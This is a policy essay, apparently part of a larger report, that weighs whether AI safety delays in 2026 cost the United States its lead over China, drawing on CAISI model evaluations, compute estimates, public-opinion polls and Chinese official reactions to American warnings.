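The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published two evaluations of Chinese models that July.

The first, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), covered a model Z.ai had released in June. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own servers and tested it on nine current benchmarks in hacking, software, science and mathematics. It combined the results with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates task difficulty and model ability together, so that models can be placed on one scale even if they took different tests. A model that scores 400 points higher on this scale has ten times the odds of solving a task. CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards so that refusals would not lower their scores.

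GLM-5.2 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which put it six months behind. In hacking, it matched a model from February, a gap of four months. Two months earlier, CAISI had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported.

The individual scores show how much a choice of test can hide:

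| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025, public) | 98.6% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond, public) | 91.4% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified, public) | 75.3% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 41.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |

The American and Chinese models score about the same on the mathematics tests, which have become too easy to separate them. On the private programming test, which no developer could have prepared for, the Chinese model scored about half as high as the American ones.

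For the second evaluation, on July 23, CAISI worked with the British institute on Kimi K3. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested only hacking and called the results preliminary. One test asked models to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's software into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, better than GLM-5.2's 24%, but it never achieved the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. The strongest models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. Another test simulated a break-in to a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack once in ten tries, while the best American models reached step 28.5 on average.

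A model can therefore be the best in the world at building web pages while being far behind at hacking websites. "Months behind" is an average over skills like these, so a different mix of skills would give a different number.

### Chips, power and people

By most counts, the United States has a far bigger lead in computing power than in models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. Wang also says seven to one, while Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates nine to one.

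The gap is wider between individual sites and companies. Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips, runs one of the country's largest AI data centers at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated from satellite images that it has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028. Huawei also makes fewer chips than Nvidia, and its chips are less powerful. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiplied the two shortfalls and estimated that Nvidia produces roughly 25 times as much total computing power. They attribute the limits on Huawei's growth to export controls.

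The 25-fold gap overstates China's disadvantage because Chinese laboratories, besides using Huawei's chips, use smuggled Nvidia chips and rent others in data centers outside China. A count of chips by location would not attribute the rented ones to China. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), published by the Russian site ServerNews, relayed an estimate that China's rented foreign capacity equals about a million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026 and will grow to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

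China has the advantage in electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast power-building program that could help China narrow the gap, including a floating wind platform as tall as a 73-story building. Plentiful power lets Huawei make up for inefficient chips by running more of them, if it can get enough. For now, chip supply seems to limit China more than electricity does. In the United States, power and building sites could become a tighter limit than chips, so the data center bans Sacks complained about are a more plausible threat to the American lead than a few weeks of safety work.

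AI researchers tend to move to where the computing power is. Wang notes that many Chinese researchers join American laboratories for higher pay, better access to chips and good colleagues. Restraint could weaken this advantage if it drives foreigners away. The June order gave them an unusually direct reason to leave by shutting Anthropic's own foreign employees out of the company's best models.

Parrack thinks the real American advantage is computing power, more than a research lead of a few months. As AI does more AI research, a country with more chips can run more artificial researchers and more experiments at once. The lead in months might shrink during a pause in training, but the United States would still have the chips to rebuild it.

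Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power when the United States could not. This objection seems especially serious, because if the United States had nine times China's computing power but five companies split it equally, each would have less than twice as much as a united Chinese project. The American advantage also depends on export controls continuing to work.

### How followers keep up

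China has perhaps a seventh of the computing power of the United States but is only three or four months behind, partly because finding a method takes far more resources than using one somebody else has found. Published research and open weights spread methods in both directions, and American companies can study open weights as easily as anyone. But weights reveal less than a description of how the model was trained would. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with a full account of its training data.

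Distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers, is a more direct way to catch up. It gives a company much of the stronger model's skill without paying for the experiments that produced it. But the company has to wait until the stronger model is available, so when an American model is late, the companies copying it are delayed too.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of a Chinese laboratory's progress comes from copying American work. If the leading American laboratories stopped making progress for six weeks, the Chinese laboratory would lose about three weeks of progress, and the American lead would shrink by three weeks instead of six.

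There is some evidence for this kind of dependence. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates that put open models about three months behind in October 2025 and four months behind in May 2026. Raschka, using a different index, put Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind in December. The frontier advanced a long way in those fourteen months and the gap hardly changed, as one would expect if advances at the frontier were helping the followers progress. The gap would also hold steady if Chinese laboratories were working independently at the same speed, though that would be surprising with so much less computing power.

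Kimi K3's uneven skills are also consistent with distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation may explain why the model is weak at hacking. American models try to refuse ordinary users who ask for working attacks, so a developer training on their outputs would collect many good web pages but few good exploits.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is harder to explain this way. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), reported in September that the model could build complete attacks by itself, as Claude Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, so Z.ai can hardly have learned the skill by questioning it. Z.ai may have copied weaker public models and worked out the rest. The limited release gave defenders a head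 start, which they used to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, but it did not stop Z.ai from developing the same ability.

Nobody has yet run the decisive test, a long American slowdown, and it may become less informative. According to the technology commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Washington and the American laboratories moved in November to block smuggled chips, offshore rental and distillation all at once. Parekh pictures the lead growing as a result from between three and six months to nine months. That would add more time than all the safety delays of 2026 could have taken away. The restrictions would also weaken the case that slowing the frontier slows China, because a laboratory that can no longer copy American models has less reason to wait for them.

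### What a delay costs in points

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough way to compare delays with the lead. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a three-month delay would forgo about 3.5 points, and shorter delays proportionally less. The last two columns of this table show how much of the lead each delay would use up if every American laboratory stopped and no Chinese one lost any time.

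| Delay | Index points, at most | Share of a 93-day lead | Share of a nine-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 3.5 | nearly all | 33% |
| Six weeks (Anthropic's pretraining delay) | 1.6 | 45% | 15% |
| 19 days (the June withdrawal) | 0.7 | 20% | 7% |
| Three days (top of Lifland's estimate for the six-week delay) | 0.1 | 3% | 1% |

These are upper bounds at the trend rate, because they are based on all progress stopping for the whole delay. In the real cases, research continued.

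Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, set a record of 174 on the index, as Bogaart and colleagues reported. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A complete six-week stop beforehand would have left the record at about 172.4, still clearly ahead of Astra. A difference of about 1.6 points would also be hard to detect in a single score. In Epoch AI's data from May, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, with an uncertainty range of 156 to 167.

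The conversion between points and months has two weaknesses. First, progress comes in jumps, so the two do not match neatly. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points in May, which would be nearly seven months at the trend rate, but it measured the lag at four months. Second, progress may be speeding up. Fable 5.2 scored above the trend, and if the index began to rise twice as fast, a six-week stop would lose 3.2 points. Someone who expects AI to accelerate its own development has more reason to worry about a delay next year than about the same delay in 2026.

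Even so, the table makes it hard to argue that the restraint of 2026 endangered the lead. A stop of several months by every American laboratory could endanger it, at least if the lead is closer to Raschka's three months than to Sacks's nine.

### Which lead matters

All of this concerns who has the best model. That matters most in a race to some decisive capability, and less than people assume for other purposes.

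Businesses often want a model that is cheap and good enough. Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the closed leader on another widely used index, at 60% of the price. It estimates that either kind of model is good enough for tasks that take a person less than eight hours, and that open models reach longer tasks about four months after closed models do. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects companies to use open models increasingly for repetitive automated work. Such customers would barely notice a six-week delay in the next Claude. Chinese developers compete for these customers partly out of necessity. DW describes firms cut off from the best chips concentrating on "good enough" open models, and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* also finds them racing along other lines, driven by Beijing's priorities as well as by shortages.

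China is already ahead in open-weight models, which foreign companies and governments can run on their own machines. In Raschka's comparison, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, about three months further behind than China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Even if Anthropic and OpenAI never paused training, they would not narrow this lead unless they released their weights. Fear of catastrophe could still hurt the United States here if it led the government to ban American companies from publishing weights. The government debated such a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla.

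Public rankings do not measure everything that matters for military use, such as what a government can do with models that have not been released to customers. Quantity matters too. Parrack points out that more computing power could give the armed forces more AI workers if they need them, and the United States has several times as much of it as China. Hacking is the military skill with the best public evidence, and a lead of six or seven months offers less protection there than it might seem to. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment with GLM-5.3, a model that anyone could download and that was well behind the best American models at the time. It studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six recent versions, for about $1,000 each.

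## Whether fear of AI lowers public support and adoption

Warnings of catastrophe could also slow American AI by turning the public against it. Sacks made this case at Davos in January 2026. He called the doomer outlook a "self-inflicted injury" and said he feared a "fit of pessimism", as Bove reported. He cited a Stanford report in which 83% of people surveyed in China saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with 39% in the United States.

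Two months earlier, Sacks had used the same figures in a post on X, where he blamed "propaganda money" from Open Philanthropy for reshaping the American debate, according to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). He was drawing on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who traces more than $1 billion of spending on existential risk (the risk that AI wipes out or permanently disempowers humanity) to a small circle of donors. Open Philanthropy replied that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks and thinks AI has enormous potential.

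Sacks is right only if Americans are much more pessimistic about AI than the Chinese, the warnings are the reason, and the pessimism slows something that matters in the race.

### Where 83% and 39% come from

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025), a yearly compilation of data about AI, took both numbers from the polling company Ipsos. Between April 19 and May 3, 2024, Ipsos (2024) surveyed 23,685 adults in 32 countries, including about 1,000 each in China and the United States. Respondents said whether they agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". The answers were about 20 months old when Sacks cited them at Davos.

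The question covers things people can buy and use, such as translation apps and shopping recommendations. A person could agree with the statement and still think a future AI might kill everyone. Among Americans, 39% agreed, 41% disagreed, and about a fifth took neither side. In China, only 10% disagreed.

The two samples also differ. Ipsos considers its American sample representative of adults under 75, but describes the Chinese one as more urban, more educated or more affluent than the population. It advises readers to treat such results as the views of the more "connected" part of a country. Hundreds of millions of people in China are outside that group, and an online panel reaches few of them. The 3.5-point margin Ipsos gives for a sample of 1,000 doesn't account for the people the panel misses.

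Some Chinese respondents may also hesitate to tell a polling company that AI's drawbacks outweigh its benefits, because their government promotes AI. There is no way to tell from Ipsos's numbers how many did. But agreement was nearly as high in Indonesia (80%) and Thailand (77%), so caution about the Chinese government is unlikely to explain most of the result. KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a study with the University of Melbourne, found that 10% of people in China thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits. That finding is consistent with Ipsos's, but KPMG's survey was also online and could have the same faults.

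So people in China probably are more optimistic than Americans, by some amount smaller than 44 points.

### Were Americans gloomy before the warnings?

Ipsos ran the first of these surveys in November and December 2021, according to Adgully's *AI has more benefits than drawbacks believe 71% urban Indians*. This was a year before ChatGPT appeared, when few people outside the field had heard warnings about AI takeover. The United States was already among the least positive countries, as Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* noted. In May and June 2023, 37% of Americans saw more benefits than drawbacks, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*. Leading AI scientists and chief executives published a joint statement about the risk of extinction that spring. A year later, the figure was Sacks's 39%. The two-point rise is within the margin of error, but a propaganda campaign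 should have pushed the number down.

Another series of polls fits Sacks's argument better. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. Warnings may have contributed, but ChatGPT came out in the same period, so many Americans first used the technology and wondered about their jobs at about the time they first heard the warnings.

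The comparison between countries is harder for Sacks to explain. In the 2024 survey, the Dutch (36%) and Belgians (38%) were less positive about AI than Americans, and Canadians (40%) and the French (41%) were about the same. Sacks said at Davos that optimism is lower in Western countries generally. If donors had reshaped the American debate, one would expect Americans to stand out from people in other rich countries, and they don't.

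### What Americans say they fear

September 2026 was a rough test of whether public opposition follows warnings of catastrophe, because the heads of the leading laboratories were giving those warnings themselves. In February, 63% of Americans said that AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The figure was 71% in an early May poll described in YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026), and 64% in a September poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, reported in Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

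The three pollsters worded their questions differently, and some people may have answered the last poll before Amodei published his essay on September 12. The question also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Even so, answers did not visibly change after the most prominent warnings yet. Most Americans already wanted AI to develop more slowly before the heads of the AI laboratories called for it.

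In the September poll, about 8 in 10 adults also called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Sacks could cite this as evidence that fear of losing control has spread well beyond specialists. But about as many said the same about protecting workers, and respondents did not have to choose between the two.

Jobs come up in almost every poll. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seven in 10 Americans thought AI would reduce the number of jobs. A 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 71% worried AI would put too many people permanently out of work, and two-thirds feared AI companions would replace human relationships. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) collected the Reuters/Ipsos findings along with data on online searches. Searches for "AI extinction" had stayed extremely low,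 even after the 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots, including that of the teenager Adam Raine.

The polls also suggest that voters care less than officials do about the race with China. Slightly under half of adults in the September poll thought it highly important for the government to compete with China. In December 2025, Fox News had asked voters to choose between developing AI carefully and advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China, and 8 in 10 chose careful development.

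### What warnings do to the people who hear them

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 that measured the effect of warnings on 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions, which were only about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. All participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, or how much those outcomes would matter.

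The headlines about existential threats frightened people slightly, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. When people in the third experiment answered the question again on a ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

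Hoes and Gilardi were mainly testing a complaint from Sacks's opponents that talk of extinction distracts people from harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. They found no consistent sign of this. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the drop was just short of statistical significance after correction and did not recur in the third experiment. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. Warnings of catastrophe therefore seem to add a worry without displacing the others.

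A Harvard event in March 2026 exposed people to much more about AI risk than five headlines. It was a talk, debate and question session about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, among 89 people who answered the same questions before and after, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development ends in extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. This gives Sacks some support, since a single event can apparently change newcomers' views a lot. But the respondents had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the change lasted.

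Neither study measured whether frightened people act on their fear. Trippenbach and colleagues came closer in October 2025, when they tested which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. They showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages on six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four of the messages and picked the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last overall. However, choosing a message in a survey is weak evidence that someone would call a member of Congress. The researchers are campaigners who want policies against AI risk, including the risk of extinction, and they had argued on psychological grounds that talking about extinction would not work.

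Extinction was the weakest of the six themes, so if donors have spent a billion dollars on talk of it to turn Americans against AI, they chose the least effective message. A version of Sacks's accusation could still be true, because Trippenbach and colleagues advise people who fear catastrophe to campaign about jobs and children instead. Money from worried donors could therefore increase opposition to AI without anyone mentioning catastrophe. But then public acknowledgment of the danger would not have caused the opposition, and officials and executives could not prevent it by keeping quiet.

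### Do pessimists use AI less?

It isn't clear whether China or the United States uses AI more. The figures for use at work seem to support Sacks. Over 80% of employees surveyed in China said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most North American and European countries, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Trust was also higher in China. These figures come from the University of Melbourne's online survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, the same project as KPMG's. Such surveys can overrepresent young, urban and educated people in emerging economies, though the differences between countries remained when the researchers controlled for age and education. In other data, which cover whole populations, AI use is higher in countries with a higher income per person, which would favor the United States.

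The evidence is clearer that Americans are using AI more while liking it less. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of adults using AI every day in their personal lives rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% in November. Daily use at work rose from 15% to 23%, and the share who never used AI at work fell from 58% to 45%. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that roughly one in four adults used chatbots daily by February 2026, though more adults expected AI to harm them and society than to help. Use might have grown even faster if Americans had been less worried about AI. But many people use it because their employer expects it or because it saves them time, even if they fear where the technology will lead.

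Slower adoption would hurt the United States most in a long economic competition, where gains depend on how many offices and factories use AI well. It would matter less in a race to build the next frontier model, unless American labs lost so much revenue that they could not pay for chips.

### Data centers

Public hostility is more likely to slow AI laboratories by holding up their data centers, since local residents can obstruct the sites and electricity these need. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, called for a moratorium on data center construction, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, wanted more limits on it. Superville and Tang reported that by September 2026 many communities were trying to block data centers and politicians of both parties were distancing themselves from them.

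Residents' reasons for opposing data centers are mostly local. Superville and Tang describe alarm in both parties about farmland, water supplies and rising electricity bills. In a Politico poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37% of respondents supported a new data center in their area and 28% opposed it. Support fell to 23% if the center would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. Higher electricity costs were the biggest concern for 29%, blackouts for 24% and job losses for 21%.

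An extra $5 a month on electricity bills is enough to lose a data center more than a third of its supporters. To win them back, a developer would do better to pay for the extra power than to ask Amodei to stop talking about AI takeover, because residents would still face higher bills if every lab leader stopped mentioning the danger. The polls cannot rule out that fear of catastrophe also has a small effect, either by uniting separate local fights over water and noise into a national movement or by making a moratorium look responsible to politicians who already wanted one.

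### Does managing the risk build trust?

Supporters of AI safety rules reply to Sacks that people will accept and use AI more readily if they can see that somebody is controlling the risks. Only 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in the data Stanford HAI compiled, against an average of 54%. Trust is higher in Singapore (81%) and Indonesia (76%), where people are also keener on AI. In the Melbourne survey, employees tended to use and trust AI more in countries where they also reported better support and governance from their employers.

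All of this evidence is correlational. People who like AI may credit their government and employer with handling it well, or a fast-growing economy may make them hopeful about everything. The idea that visible safety work raises adoption is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak, and Europe doesn't fit it well. According to *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), the EU's approach to regulation is the closest of any major power's to what the public wants. Yet the Dutch, Belgians and French are about as gloomy about AI as Americans. Denying the risk has not obviously reassured anyone either. In the September poll, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, though many of them presumably disapprove of his handling of most issues.

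China is a difficult example for Sacks because the country he holds up as a model of optimism has binding AI rules, and people there want AI regulated about as much as more pessimistic Americans do. Since August 2023, companies offering chatbots to the Chinese public have had to pass security assessments and register their algorithms. The rules, which also restrict political content, were already in force when Ipsos recorded its 83%. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,036 in China, and found that support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. Chinese respondents were less inclined than most others to put safety ahead of innovation, and they also came from a survey company's panel.

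## How Beijing interprets American warnings

Chinese leaders may take American talk of AI catastrophe as a sign that Washington is losing its nerve, and push harder. Trump hinted at this on September 14, 2026, when he wrote that only China was happy about the alarm over AI. A spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry commented on the alarm the same day and did not appear to welcome it.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

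Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. A costly signal is an action that would leave people worse off unless they meant it. A government engages in cheap talk when it says it wants peace, and sends a costly signal when it pulls its troops back from the border. Cheap talk can still inform a listener whose interests match the speaker's, because the speaker then has no reason to lie, but rivals can rarely assume that their interests match.

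Stopping a training run can be stronger evidence of sincere fear than publishing a warning. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 30% chance that an American laboratory sincerely fears its own models and a 70% chance that it is pretending. If a sincere laboratory and a pretending one are equally likely to publish a warning, the officials should stay at 30% after reading it. Now suppose the laboratory stops a training run, which a sincere one would do 60% of the time and a pretending one 10% of the time. The officials should then raise their estimate to (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1), or 72%.

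By this standard Amodei's September essay was close to cheap talk, and some Chinese readers already suspected that such warnings were profitable. On June 4 Anthropic had called on the world's leading laboratories to slow down or pause together. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had filed confidentially for a stock market listing three days before the call and released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 five days after it. According to the paper, a reputation for safety appeals to investors, and the figures Anthropic cited as evidence of danger also advertised its models' capabilities.

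In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its Pentagon contract's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Anthropic said it stood to lose billions of dollars in revenue that year. Fudan's analysts treated the refusal as brand-building too, which shows that a suspicious enough audience can dismiss a company's stated principles even when the company risks large losses over them.

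It also matters who sends the signal. The fear is that Beijing will think the American government irresolute, but Amodei does not speak for the government, and Trump contradicted him within two days. In September, Beijing heard a warning from several companies and an emphatic denial from the president, which is poor evidence that the government's resolve had weakened.

### Three ways to read a warning

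Chinese leaders could see an American admission of danger as weakness, because frightened people hesitate. They could see it as a trick to make China slow down while the United States keeps its lead. Or they could see a sincere fear that they share. Each reading should lead to different behavior:

| Reading | Response to the warnings | China's own AI | In talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness | Stay quiet, or encourage them | Press ahead, perhaps faster | Demand more in return for cooperation |
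| Trick | Denounce them | Press ahead and rely less on American technology | Treat safety proposals as containment |
| Shared concern | Echo them | Tighten controls, and slow down if the United States verifiably does | Seek incident reports and mutual limits |

The pace of Chinese AI development doesn't show whether Beijing sees American warnings as a sign of weakness or as a trick, because China would keep building in either case. Its public reactions are more useful evidence. If Beijing thought the warnings were leading the United States to slow down, it would have good reason to let them continue, and perhaps to praise them, but if it suspected a trick, it would have reason to say so publicly. Both views can also exist within the government, since a security ministry and a commerce ministry need not agree.

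### Who said what in September

Some reports mistook China's response to another American accusation for a response to Amodei's essay. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the essay further proof that America was pursuing technological hegemony. But Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) dates the ministry's remarks about hegemony to September 9, three days before Amodei published the essay. The ministry was answering three American security agencies, which had just accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

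The Foreign Ministry answered a question about the essay, as Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) shows. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) attributes the Cold War language to Global Times, a state-run newspaper.

| Date | Speaker | Statement | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 9 | Commerce Ministry | Washington wants "technological hegemony"; China will retaliate if it suppresses Chinese AI companies | The American accusations about distillation |
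| September 13 | Global Times editorial | The essay is a "Cold War playbook" full of "containment provisions" | Amodei's essay |
| September 14 | Foreign Ministry | "Fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" serve nobody | A reporter's question about the essay |

In English, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun seems to dismiss the danger of AI itself, but the Chinese is less clear. In Xinhua's Chinese report, he objects to people spreading "all kinds of threat narratives", which could mean stories about AI threatening humanity or about China threatening America. The reporter had asked about both, citing the laboratory chiefs' call to slow down and Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. The headline shortens the phrase to "AI threat narratives", which is also ambiguous.

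All of this suggests that Beijing is much more likely to see American warnings as a trick than as a sign of weakness. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted three Chinese experts, all of them critical. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted to protect his company from cheaper Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said that a company whose product seems to decide the fate of civilization becomes "strategic infrastructure" and gains a higher valuation.

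Chinese commentary also occasionally treated American caution as a sign of weakness. In July, after news broke that the two governments planned talks on AI, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for them because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). In September Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, told Qi that Chinese progress had made American companies nervous, and that a leader struggling to stay ahead will want its rivals to slow down.

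But the argument about signals holds only if Chinese analysts see a lack of American resolve that Beijing could exploit. These commentators thought America was losing ground but would fight to keep it. The July commentators expected Washington to tighten its controls on China, and Ma predicted that no American company would actually slow down.

This evidence is limited because Beijing, too, can say things publicly that it doesn't believe. A government that privately saw weakness might still denounce the warnings to please its own public or win over other countries, and it would be unlikely to announce a plan to take advantage. The September statements show how Beijing wanted people to see the essay, but they are weaker evidence of what Xi and his advisers concluded.

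### Which half of the essay was Beijing answering?

In his essay, Amodei warned that AI might soon escape control and asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. He wrote that his proposed measures against China could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Chinese readers could therefore see from the essay itself that he wanted to hold their country back.

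Most of the Chinese criticism addressed Amodei's demand for restrictions on China. Global Times counted 12 mentions of China in the essay. Xiang Ligang, another of its experts, called the argument contradictory because Amodei asked for restrictions to slow China down while saying that pacing would eventually need Chinese cooperation. Liu, though cynical about valuations, added that people should take the long-term risks seriously. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described Beijing's difficulty to the Associated Press by asking, if America wants China's help with safety while cutting off its computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

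In its statement, the Commerce Ministry likewise objected to restrictions but accepted the subject of risk. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies, but it also said that both countries should handle the risks of AI responsibly and that China was willing to talk. A careful rival will pay more attention to Washington's chip controls than to verbal warnings, because the controls are already in force and do China considerable harm.

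Beijing probably would not have warmly welcomed a warning even with no chip controls attached. In June, Anthropic proposed that laboratories in several countries pause together under conditions they could all check, but Fudan's analysts were still suspicious. They doubted that anyone could verify a pause, because a company can train a model unseen in a private data center, and they noted that Anthropic had not clearly committed to slowing down.

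They also drew heavily on American critics, citing Sacks's claim that Anthropic wanted to suppress cheaper open-source rivals and Altman's description of Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing". Global Times quoted the American investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic. If Chinese readers saw the warnings as a trick rather than a sign of weakness, the Americans who call them a sales pitch are partly responsible. These critics have also made it harder for a sincere warning to persuade anyone in Beijing, which matters if Washington ever wants China to agree to limits.

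### From Washington to Shenzhen

The two governments kept talking after the essay, but the essay did not prompt their talks. Trump and Xi had agreed on a dialogue between their governments at their summit in May, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The continued talks show at most that the September quarrel did not stop a plan made four months earlier.

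On September 24, ten days after China's Foreign Ministry complained of fear-mongering, Xi raised the question of controlling AI at the White House with Trump, who had called the danger a hoax. According to the ministry's account, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi said that "AI must be kept under human control" and that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", continue their dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and jointly prevent its misuse.

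Late on September 25 the White House published its list of results. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the list as promising a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to SI", with the next meeting by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Neither side explained which incidents would count or what it would tell the other.

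China confirmed the substance of the agreement the next day but used a different name for the technology. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) calls it artificial intelligence throughout. The difference could be trivial, or Chinese officials may have been unwilling to adopt a term that usually means AI far beyond human ability, or one that Trump had picked.

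The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but that he gave no details. Joint guardrails suggest measures that both countries take together, whereas keeping AI under human control is a goal that each could pursue, or claim to pursue, by itself.

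Trump's phrase was not a sign that he had changed his mind about rules, either. On the day of the meeting, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that he still opposed global regulation. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. Even if fully implemented, it would restrict how armies use AI but not what laboratories build.

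These meetings give the shared-concern reading modest support. A government that regarded the whole subject as an American trick would have had little reason to set up a channel for reporting incidents. But neither side gave up anything in the talks, and a Chinese government that saw the warnings as a sign of weakness would also have attended, if only to learn more about American failures.

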